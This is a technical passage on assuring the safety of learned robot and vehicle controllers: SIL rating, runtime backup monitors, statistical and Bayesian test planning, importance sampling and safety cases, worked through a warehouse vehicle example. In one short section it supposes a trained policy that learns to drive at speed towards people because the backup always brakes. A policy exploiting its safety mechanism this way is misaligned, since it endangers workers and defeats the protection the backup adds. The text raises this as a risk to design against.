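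### Why IEC 61508 counts by the hour

IEC 61508 would rate this backup by failures per hour rather than per rescue, because a vehicle that drives continuously would need about 88 rescues a year and the per-demand rating applies only up to one a year.

The distinction exists because a broken backup stays broken until somebody notices. Suppose its brake fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours. The backup is next needed 100 hours later on average, so nearly every brake failure leads to an accident, at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. If the backup were needed only once in many years, a technician would probably find the fault first, and the fraction of time that the brake is broken would matter more than how often it breaks. Safety standards therefore require *proof tests*, which look for hidden failures. Testing the brake automatically at the start of every three-minute mission would reduce the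 accident rate from this fault to about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour.

Using the wrong column would make the backup look much better than it is, because a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand is SIL 4, while the owner's hourly limit falls in SIL 2. The per-demand column applies only if the policy needs the backup no more than once a year, or about $10^{-4}$ times per hour. Carrone considers even that rate to be at the very limit of what testing can practically demonstrate.

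### Backups in experiments

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a valid filter, which judges an action by simulating what would follow. The filtered policy also earned at least as much reward as policies from constrained policy optimization and from an unconstrained algorithm. Without a filter, constrained algorithms do far worse on such benchmarks. A second filter, which used an error-prone estimate instead of simulation, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

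The later paper by Jäger and colleagues shows how much depends on the model of the machine. Their delivery robot has to stay within one metre of its path, and its backups are two versions of a standard path-following controller. To test the backups, they injected faults that reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the monitor's own equations of motion, the robot always stayed within the limit. On the physical robot, predicting one decision ahead was not nearly enough. These are the totals over three curves and three combinations of backups:

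| How far the monitor predicted ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 250 ms | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 500 ms | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 750 ms | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor delay. Predicting further ahead compensated for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues chose how far by trial and error, so their proof does not cover this correction. Seventy interventions without a violation show only that the backup fails in less than about 4% of interventions, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is 400 times the failure rate of one in 10,000 that the warehouse owner could accept.

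They then tested a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, with predictions 600 ms ahead, the backup intervened about once per run for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. So the backup hardly interfered with the network, although three runs is a very small sample.

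In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the backup often stopped a simulated car unnecessarily. They made a learned driver ignore a parked obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the backup and in none with it. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished the route in all ten runs without the backup but in only one with it, because the backup braked for the obstacle anyway.

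### What the monitor can detect

A monitor that uses the same camera as the policy may miss the same people that the policy misses. In the earlier example, the policy hits a kneeling worker in $9 \times 10^{-7}$ of missions. If the monitor fails whenever the policy does, this situation alone causes $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is 18 times the limit.

A separate sensor with a simpler task can prevent this. The monitor in Bansal and colleagues uses a laser scanner to detect whether something is there, without classifying it. It provably detects any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

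$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Suppose $k = 0.05$ and $b = 0.1$ metres. The warehouse vehicle needs 2.2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so it can stop for any stationary object at least 21 centimetres high. This includes a kneeling worker, even if nobody thought of one during training. I​n this respect the backup is better than any of the training methods. The guarantee assumes that the scanner works and that the obstacle stands still, however, so the engineer would have to extend it to people who walk.

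Better algorithms cannot make up for missing information. Suppose an empty aisle and an aisle with a hidden person produce nearly the same sensor readings, but it is only safe to continue in the first. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the probability that the monitor permits something unsafe, $\beta$ the probability that it fails to permit the useful action when that is safe, and $\delta$ measures how far the two distributions of readings differ, from 0 to 1. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\bar\alpha$ has to be practically zero, the monitor must hold the vehicle back at least 90% of the time even when the aisle is empty. The owner can improve this only by getting more information, for instance from a scanner mounted at the end of the rack.

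The monitor also protects only against the hazards in its rules. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. The car completed 44% of 108 runs and entered a restricted zone in 31%. Adding a Simplex backup that checked only for driving hazards changed neither figure. With a monitor that also predicted violations of the mission's rules, the car completed 73% of runs and entered a restricted zone in 15%. In a warehouse, the restricted zone might be a pedestrian walkway, and a monitor with no record of the walkway won't keep the vehicle off it.

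### Chattering and needless stops

If the monitor returns control as soon as the vehicle is back in the recovery set, the policy may accelerate and trigger the backup again at once. This *chattering* wears out the brakes, and rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The minimum time $T_d$ in the switching rule prevents this. Another remedy is to return control only when the vehicle is well inside the set. Filters based on control barrier functions can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off.

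Some designs avoid abrupt switches by mixing the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup as the danger grows, but the mixture can be worse than either command. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, the averaged command may steer straight into it.

Needless stops are harder to get rid of, because engineers usually can't calculate the recovery set exactly and have to use a smaller set that they can prove safe. Jäger and colleagues enlarged theirs by combining the two backups, one with a larger recovery set and one that recovers faster. In simulation, this let the main controller stray up to 0.71 metres from the path before an intervention, compared with 0.60 and 0.66 metres for the individual backups. But making a backup more complicated weakens the argument for trusting it, and on the physical robot the combination caused all three violations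 in the row for 500 ms.

Bansal and colleagues reduced needless stops by giving the monitor the lane positions, which raised the number of completed runs from one to seven out of ten. These positions come from the learned driver, and safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use such information. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable here because lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection. If it did, a single fault could disable both the driver's obstacle detection and the monitor. The argument is only partly convincing, because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors, and fog could impair both. The paper's analysis shows a higher risk than with the original monitor when both fail at once.

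### Policies that rely on the backup

If developers train a policy with the backup switched on and without a penalty for interventions, the policy may learn to depend on them. For example, it may drive at full speed towards people, because this saves time and the backup always brakes at the last moment. With one rescue per mission, or 20 an hour, the backup could fail in at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of rescues to meet the requirement, and the owner would have gained nothing by adding it.

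The simplest reply is to count each rescue by the backup controller as a cost. A limit of one rescue in 100 hours is $5 \times 10^{-4}$ per mission, so a million training missions at this limit contain 500 rescues on average, compared with 0.05 dangerous failures at the owner's limit. The rescues give the algorithm data to learn from, so a constrained Markov decision process is much better suited to limiting rescues than to limiting accidents. The policy can still learn to stay just inside the recovery set, where small errors in the monitor's model matter most.

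Training without the backup has a different drawback. A rescue may leave the vehicle half a metre from a person, and the policy then has to choose the next command in a position it has rarely or never encountered.

### Machines that cannot stop

The warehouse backup is *fail-safe*, and its task ends once the vehicle stops. The backup for an aircraft in flight must be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps the aircraft flying after the policy fails, until the aircraft can land. Its recovery set must account for altitude, fuel and distance to a runway, and can shrink while the backup is in control.

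The backup also has to keep working for much longer. If its hardware fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, the probability of a failure is about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ during two seconds of braking, but $3 \times 10^{-5}$ during a three-hour flight to another airport. The limit is also stricter. The figure cited earlier for a key aircraft component is $10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per flight hour, so if the policy needs rescue once in 100 hours, at most one rescue in ten million can fail. Hardware faults alone would make rescues fail 300 times as often as that.

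An aircraft therefore needs several backups, preferably of different designs to reduce common-cause failures. Each additional design needs its own recovery set and proof, and the engineer also has to show that switching between backups is safe.

Many machines can stop safely in some places but not others. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is a hazard. Even in the warehouse, the owner has to list the places where stopping is dangerous, such as in front of a fire exit or under a closing door, and either keep the vehicle from needing the backup there or build a backup that can drive it clear.

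## How much testing would show the requirement is met?

The owner could test whether the policy stays within one dangerous failure per 20 million missions by letting it drive and counting the failures, but a limit this strict would take centuries to test with one vehicle. A backup controller, prior knowledge, a search for difficult situations or a mathematical proof can shorten the test, but each replaces some of the driving with an assumption that needs its own evidence.

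### The rule of three

As shown earlier, a policy that fails dangerously on a fraction $p$ of independent missions completes $n$ of them without a failure with a probability of about $e^{-np}$. A failure-free test is strong evidence if a policy at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing it:

$$e^{-np} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For $p = 5 \times 10^{-8}$, the vehicle needs 60 million failure-free missions, or 3 million hours. That is 342 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or about 3.4 years for a hundred. The 95% confidence level means that a policy whose failure probability exceeds the limit would have at most about a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a policy that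 passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

Even a policy with a tenth of the allowed rate of dangerous failures has a 26% chance of failing such a test by having at least one in 60 million missions. Supporting the same claim takes 95 million missions if there is one failure and 126 million if there are two.

A policy could also pass by chance if developers retrain it after every failed test and start the test again. If each new version is exactly at the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not that at least one has passed. The owner should ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

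The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same, that somebody notices every dangerous failure, and that missions are independent. If a stack of crates makes 20 successive missions succeed or fail together, 60 million missions amount to 3 million independent trials. These support only a claim that the failure rate is below $10^{-6}$ per mission, which is 20 times the limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did.

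Finally, the test missions must be a random sample of those in actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if the selection favors easy cases, with a correlation of about 0.1 between whether a case is selected and the model's accuracy on it, testing half of all possible cases is no more informative than a random sample of 100. Their argument concerns image collections, where random sampling is rarely possible. The warehouse owner, however, can test on the orders that actually come in, although the result then applies only to that warehouse.

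### Counting rescues instead of accidents

With the backup controller, the requirement was at most one rescue per 100 hours and at most one failed rescue in 10,000. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a rescue support the first limit, and 30,000 rescues without a failure support the second. Each claim has a 5% chance of error, so confidence that both limits are met is at least 90%. To reach 95% overall, the owner needs about 370 hours without a rescue and 37,000 rescues without a failure.

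One vehicle can complete the 300 hours in less than two weeks. But a policy that needs exactly one rescue per 100 hours would almost certainly fail this test, so the developers should aim for about one per 1,000 hours. A policy with that rate would pass 74% of the time.

The 30,000 rescues are harder to obtain. At one per 100 hours, they would take 3 million hours to occur naturally, so the backup would not have reduced the testing time. The engineer has to provoke them, for example by feeding the vehicle bad commands while a dummy moves into its path. At one per minute, this takes 500 hours. But staged rescues may be easier than those the policy will need in real use. If every dummy stands upright in good light, 30,000 successes are little evidence that the backup would protect a person crouching behind a rack.

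It is also hard to tell which interventions were rescues. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct from the log what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation. A cautious owner would count every intervention against the policy, but count only the necessary ones as successes for the backup.

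### What fleets of driverless cars can show

Butler and Finelli made their argument about the limits of testing in 1993, the same year Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. Under the rule of three, an aircraft component with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour needs 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or over 340,000 years. The warehouse limit is a thousand times less strict, so a large fleet could complete the 3 million hours required.

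Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied such calculations to driverless cars in 2016. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reproduce their figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a driverless car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. At the time of the 2020 paper, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown that their death rate was no more than about 14 times the human rate.

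Fleets have driven much further since then, and a large enough fleet can show that its rate of fatal crashes is below a human benchmark. It can show this much sooner for minor crashes, which are more frequent. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of fatal ones, because the two may have different causes. A fleet's record also combines many software versions, so a good five-year average could include a recent version that is worse than the others. And a benchmark for all American roads is a poor comparison if the fleet drives only in a few sunny cities.

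Companies have also reported disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend these forecasts for planning but reject them as a basis for safety decisions. The number of disengagements depends on both how nervous the driver is and how good the car is. A falling trend is also weak evidence about the rare failures that a driver would have no time to prevent.

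A fleet provides evidence only after people have been exposed to the vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy in stages, so that a company limits the risk early on and uses safe operation at each stage to support stronger predictions. The warehouse owner might start with two vehicles, then run ten, then a hundred. This limits the harm from a bad policy, but the early stages still depend mostly on evidence from before deployment.

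### Starting with a belief

The rule of three does not account for what the engineer knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results. However, an engineer who can defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target" can rarely defend a whole distribution. Using a convenient formula to fill in the rest of the distribution adds assumptions, which can largely determine the answer after a test with no failures.

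*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the statement that the engineer can defend. Among all the distributions that agree with it, the method finds the one that gives the least favorable result. Suppose the engineer has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, a target stricter than the limit $p$. After $n$ failure-free missions, the worst case is a policy that has a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$ and a rate just above $p$ otherwise. The confidence that the policy meets the limit is then

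$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human fatality rate, with a target one hundredth as high. With 90% prior confidence in the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. With 10%, the requirement is 476 million. The same calculation for the warehouse, with a target of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per mission, gives:

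| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free missions for 95% confidence | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 104 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 59 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 15 million | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who starts out 50% sure that a neural network is a hundred times better than required needs almost exactly as many missions as under the rule of three. One who starts out 95% sure needs none, because that already implies being at least 95% sure that the requirement is met. At 90%, one vehicle would still have to drive for 86 years, and the engineer would have to justify being 90% sure before testing.

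Zhao and colleagues would base such confidence on past experience, mainly on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. Their method is meant for simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Dong and colleagues suggest that their reliability estimates for classifiers could supply prior knowledge about learned components. Engineers have much less experience with learned policies than with braking systems, so the method is more useful for the backup. There, 90% confidence in a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per rescue would reduce the required number of rescues from 30,000 to about 7,500.

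The conservative method is also very sensitive to failures. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 deaths and the claim that its death rate is at least 20% below the human rate. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior, but 79 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. An engineer also can't use the same worst-case distribution for every question, because one that is conservative for the confidence in a limit can be too optimistic for the expected failure rate.

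Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with the test data. They consider a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, and an assessor who sees one failure after a long run of successes. A finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, but if it does, confidence can drop to zero and stay there. This is because a skeptic could have believed beforehand that a good monitor never fails in that way, so the failure would prove that this one isn't good. The less detailed log can therefore lead to a more favorable conclusion, even though the assessor uses conservative methods in both cases. Establishing a minimum probability for each kind of failure in advance makes the number of further successes needed finite again.

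### Searching for failures

Simulating only encounters with people reduces the number of runs needed, because it skips the uneventful driving. Suppose a person steps out from behind a rack on one mission in 10,000, and the policy fails in one of 2,000 such encounters and never otherwise. It then fails on one mission in 20 million, which is the owner's limit. By the rule of three, 6,000 simulated encounters without a failure give as much evidence that the policy meets the limit as 60 million ordinary missions without a failure.

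*Importance sampling* is the general form of this idea. The engineer draws the starting conditions $x$ of each mission from a distribution $q$ that favors difficult cases, instead of their real distribution $p_X$, and corrects for this with a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if mission $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. If $q$ makes a situation 10,000 times as common as in reality, each failure in it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that includes every situation in which the policy can fail. The choice of $q$ affects only how much the estimate varies. It varies least if the engineer samples each $x$ in proportion to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from that start.

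Nobody knows $f$ in advance, and a good policy fails too rarely for an algorithm to learn $f$ from its failures. But policies fail often early in training, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network on those failures to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find failures of the final policy, they drew many random starts, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

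They tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls, with five trained policies for each. These are the median results:

| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
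| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, so a random test with as many runs could easily have found no failures. In another experiment with 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

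The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The second reduction is smaller because an estimate has to cover all the ways in which the policy fails, while a search can stop at one failure. The owner needs the estimate, and would need 1.8 million missions instead of 60 million if the 34-fold reduction carried over to the warehouse. There is no evidence that it would, because the humanoid failed about 180 times as often as the owner allows.

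The method assumes that weaker policies fail in ways related to how the final one fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when this assumption is false, and one of their results shows how that can happen. The final policy for one humanoid no longer failed from any of the starts that had caused failures in training, but it still failed from others. In the warehouse, early policies may hit people because they brake too late, while the final policy may fail only when it doesn't recognise a kneeling worker. The predictor would then select the wrong situations to test, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low.

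As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and relying on those results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. At the owner's limit, however, random tests would almost never find several failures, so the safeguard would rarely take effect.

Hardware engineers use a comparable technique, accelerated testing, which exposes a part to extra heat or load until it breaks. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that this works only if the engineer understands why the part fails, and that neural networks may have many interacting causes of failure. Salako and Muhammad report that engineers have since applied importance sampling to complete automated-driving systems. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who argue that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating how much risk remains and judging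 how far to trust the simulator. Searching for failures is an excellent way to reject a bad policy, but it gives much weaker evidence that a policy is good enough.

### Calculating the failure probability

A proof can cover infinitely many starting states at once, which no test can do. Bacci and Parker use *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates the probability of an event in a finite model instead of estimating it from a sample. Their method has four steps:

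1. Divide the possible states into boxes, for example all positions between 2.0 and 2.1 metres combined with all speeds between 1.0 and 1.1 m/s.
2. Split each box until the neural network provably chooses the same action everywhere in each part.
3. Calculate which boxes the system can reach next, including after a fault in carrying out the action.
4. Find the highest probability of reaching a failure, assuming the worst possible state within each box.

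Because of the last step, the result is an upper bound on the true probability. If the bound is too high to be useful, the program divides the boxes further and repeats the calculation.

Bacci and Parker studied a pendulum and a pole on a cart, assuming that each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. They found regions of starting states with a failure bound of zero or close to it. But the calculations covered only seven time steps, and they took roughly 50 and 30 minutes on a desktop computer. Seven steps of the warehouse vehicle last 0.7 seconds, a third of the time it needs to stop from full speed, and a mission has 1,800 steps. The pendulum's model grew to about 225,000 boxes with only two state variables, and the vehicle's state includes every person in the aisle.

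Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, combine proofs with the operational profile. They start from a small range of starting states, wide enough to cover sensor errors, and calculate a region that contains every path the robot could take from there. If this region never touches an obstacle, the starting range is safe. They then weight each starting range's failure probability by how often that range occurs, as in the earlier sum over situations.

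They applied this to an underwater robot that docks in a cage, using 500 starting states from a real water tank. As expected of a worst-case method, the result was more pessimistic than that of ordinary sampling. The calculated regions grow with every step because errors accumulate, and nearly all starting ranges appeared unsafe with the original version of their verification tool. Their improved version gave tighter regions and cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to 6.7. The robot's estimated reliability was still low, which they attribute to training that rewarded fast docking but not safety.

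This method still depends on sampling, because the 500 starting ranges do not cover every possible start. Even if all 500 had been safe, the rule of three would support only the claim that fewer than 0.6% of starts are unsafe. The method would avoid sampling only if the ranges covered the entire operational profile. Dong and colleagues name scalability as an open problem, along with the need for a complete model of the robot and its surroundings. For the owner's vehicle, such calculations are realistic for braking towards a single obstacle but not for a whole mission among people.

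### A robot arm rated SIL 2

One study assigned a safety integrity level to a learned policy directly from test runs. Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, trained a robot arm to grasp a cube, with penalties for collisions and excessive speed. They compared it with a conventionally trained policy in 500 simulated runs and about 20 real runs in each of two scenarios. They counted collisions and speed violations as failures, and took the reciprocal of the average number of steps between them as the "probability of failure on demand":

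| | Steps per failure | Reported probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, simulated | 594 | 0.0017 |
| Safety-trained, simulated | 550 | 0.0018 |
| Conventional, real | 440 | 0.0023 |
| Safety-trained, real | 742 | 0.0013 |

All four figures lie between 0.001 and 0.01, the per-demand band for SIL 2, and a safety expert confirmed this rating for both policies.

The figures do not support this claim. The hourly column applies because a step of a continuously moving arm is not a demand on a safety function. Even if each step lasted a full hour, one failure in 742 steps would be $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ failures per hour, more than 100 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. In the real runs without an obstacle, the safety-trained arm averaged 0.4 collisions and 1.05 speed violations per run.

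Abbas and colleagues state that the failures in their setup were not hazardous. If so, they were not dangerous failures, and their frequency has no bearing on a SIL. The sample was also too small. Even twenty runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate per run is below 14%, and that limit is above the per-demand band for SIL 1. The conventional policy, trained without the extra safety penalties, also received SIL 2, so the rating does not measure what the safety training was supposed to add.

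### Errors in the simulator

The study is more useful as a warning about simulators. In simulated tests during training, the safety-trained arm averaged 0.018 speed violations per run in the scenario without an obstacle. On the real arm, the figure was 58 times as high. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the simulator's physics engine, which calculates contacts and forces.

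An error like this limits what any amount of simulation can show. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a mission ends safely in the simulator but would end in a dangerous failure in the warehouse. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \delta.$$

Billions of simulated missions can push the upper bound on $p_{\text{sim}}$ close to zero, but they don't change $\delta$. If the simulator omits something that turns one mission in a million into an accident, the real failure rate is at least 20 times the owner's limit, whatever the simulated failure rate. The engineer would need 60 million real missions without such a mismatch to demonstrate by direct comparison that $\delta$ is below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so using the simulator would not reduce the amount of real driving.

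Checking the simulator piece by piece is more practical, for example by measuring braking distances on different floors and recording how fast people walk. This works well for the backup, whose success depends on a few such quantities, but less well for a policy that steers by camera images, because nobody can list everything in an image that might affect the policy's behavior.

### After the warehouse or the policy changes

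Suppose the policy has completed 60 million missions without a dangerous failure, and the owner then introduces the staggered shifts that raise the share of missions through a shift change from 0.1% to 1%. The test included only 60,000 missions through a shift change, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ on the failure rate in those missions. At the new frequency, shift changes alone could contribute $5 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per mission, ten times the limit. The policy may still meet the requirement, but the old test no longer shows that it does.

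Most of the evidence is still usable. If people behave as before within each situation, the engineer can keep the results for quiet aisles and add missions during shift changes. Showing that failures during shift changes alone stay within the overall limit takes 600,000 failure-free missions, and leaving room for failures in other situations takes more. This is a good reason to record the situation with every test mission, since a total can't be divided by situation afterwards.

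Retraining is harder to deal with because it can change the failure rate in every situation. Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative method to a new version, using the developers' confidence that it is no worse than the old one. In their car example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the human rate. With the same assumptions, the equivalent for the warehouse is 15 million failure-free missions by the old policy:

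| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further missions for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 4 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 39 million |

Evidence from the old version counts in full only if the developers are certain that the new version is no worse. If they are 80% confident, the new version needs more than twice as much testing as the old one did from scratch. This is because the calculation for the old version started from 90% confidence that it met a very strict target, while the calculation for the new one starts only from the developers' claim that it is probably no worse.

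A very long record for the old version can even increase the testing that the new one needs. If the developers had any initial doubt that the new version is at least as good as the old one, then the better the old one looks, the more likely the new one is to be worse.

For a retrained neural network, 99% confidence is hard to justify. The developers could compare both versions in the same simulated missions, but finding no difference in a million missions cannot rule out a new fault that appears once in ten million. Littlewood's advice to treat repaired software as a new program is the safer choice for the policy itself.

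The backup makes this advice practical. After each retraining, the owner repeats the 300 hours without a rescue, which takes one vehicle twelve and a half days instead of 342 years. The results of the 30,000 staged rescues still apply to the unchanged backup only if the new policy needs rescuing from the same kinds of situations. If it takes bends faster, for instance, the engineer has to stage new rescues in bends.

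## What must a safety case for a learned controller contain?

A *safety case* sets out the evidence and reasoning a reviewer needs to judge whether a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse vehicle, thirty thousand successful rescues in a test are not enough by themselves. The safety case must also give reasons to believe that staged rescues resemble real ones, that the results still apply after the latest software update, and that the owner's limit is strict enough. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) names standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste that recommend safety cases.

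### Claims, evidence, arguments and context

A *claim* asserts a property of the system, such as "The train is safe" (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). *Evidence* establishes facts that bear on the claim. An *argument* is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim. A *side claim* supplies an assumption the argument needs. The *context* gives the definitions and conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold.

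One branch of the case for the vehicle's backup controller might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The backup fails in at most one rescue in 10,000 |
| Context | Dry floors, speeds up to 2 m/s, the current brakes and scanner |
| Evidence | A log of 30,000 staged rescues without a failure |
| Argument | By the rule of three, such a log limits the failure probability to $10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence |
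| Side claim | The staged rescues were at least as hard as real ones |

The side claim is the weakest part of the argument, since staged rescues may be easier than real ones. An engineer who omits it still relies on it, but a reviewer is less likely to question it.

### An argument for reinforcement learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose a general argument for controllers that may keep learning while in use. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and the context has to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. Four smaller claims support it:

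1. The system is in a safe configuration.
2. The system can reconfigure itself safely, meaning that what it learns from a reward or a cost introduces no new hazardous behavior.
3. If it cannot reconfigure safely, it can make a safe transition to a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The warehouse policy does not learn while it drives. Its configuration is one version of the policy and the backup, and a reconfiguration is the release of a retrained version. To support the second claim, the owner needs a release procedure, such as repeating the 300 hours without a rescue. The third claim depends on the backup's recovery set, and the fourth depends on the list of places where stopping is dangerous.

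Bragg and Habli note that a system can fail safe only if it recognises that it can no longer operate safely, but none of the four claims explicitly covers this. A policy that overlooks a kneeling worker will never itself trigger the transition to a safe state. The vehicle's safety case therefore needs a fifth claim, that a separate monitor detects the danger in time.

Bragg and Habli also warn against too much caution. A system that makes no mistakes during training may learn less about what is safe, so they suggest letting it make them in a simulator. Once the system is in use, switching to a fail-safe state at the wrong moment can be dangerous. A self-driving car travelling at high speed might do better to slow down before handing control to a human driver.

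The paper covers only the argument and leaves the evidence for the claims to later work. It is a good outline, but a developer still needs to know what to produce and when.

### Six stages and a simulated vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, provide such a procedure. They call it AMLAS-RL and adapted it at the University of York from an earlier one that covers *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Their demonstration uses a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The six stages are:

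1. *Scoping.* The team describes the system and its surroundings and assigns safety requirements to the policy. In the example, a HAZOP study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the load at substantial risk.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team translates these requirements into a form that a reinforcement-learning engineer can use. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so in this case the requirements stayed the same.
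3. *Data management.* A supervised model needs a dataset, but a policy generates its own data by acting. The developers therefore write a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see.
4. *Model learning.* The developers choose the reward, train the policy and run their internal tests. The example rewards progress towards the goal and subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.
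5. *Model verification.* The independent team carries out its plan, which concentrates on finding out when the policy fails.
6. *Model deployment.* The team tests the policy inside the complete system and keeps a log of erroneous behavior. The log has to record sequences of states, because a single state rarely explains a policy's failure.

The vehicle had to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching the goal before its energy ran out, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of colliding with the obstacle. The developers ran 1,000 internal test missions. The verification team then ran 500 missions with random positions and another 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behavior, and calculated the same quantities from that model.

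| | Required | Internal test | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Calculated from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

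Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They therefore send the team back to the third stage, and the vehicle is never deployed. The procedure worked as intended here, because an independent team found a weakness that the developers' random tests had missed.

### What the test results support

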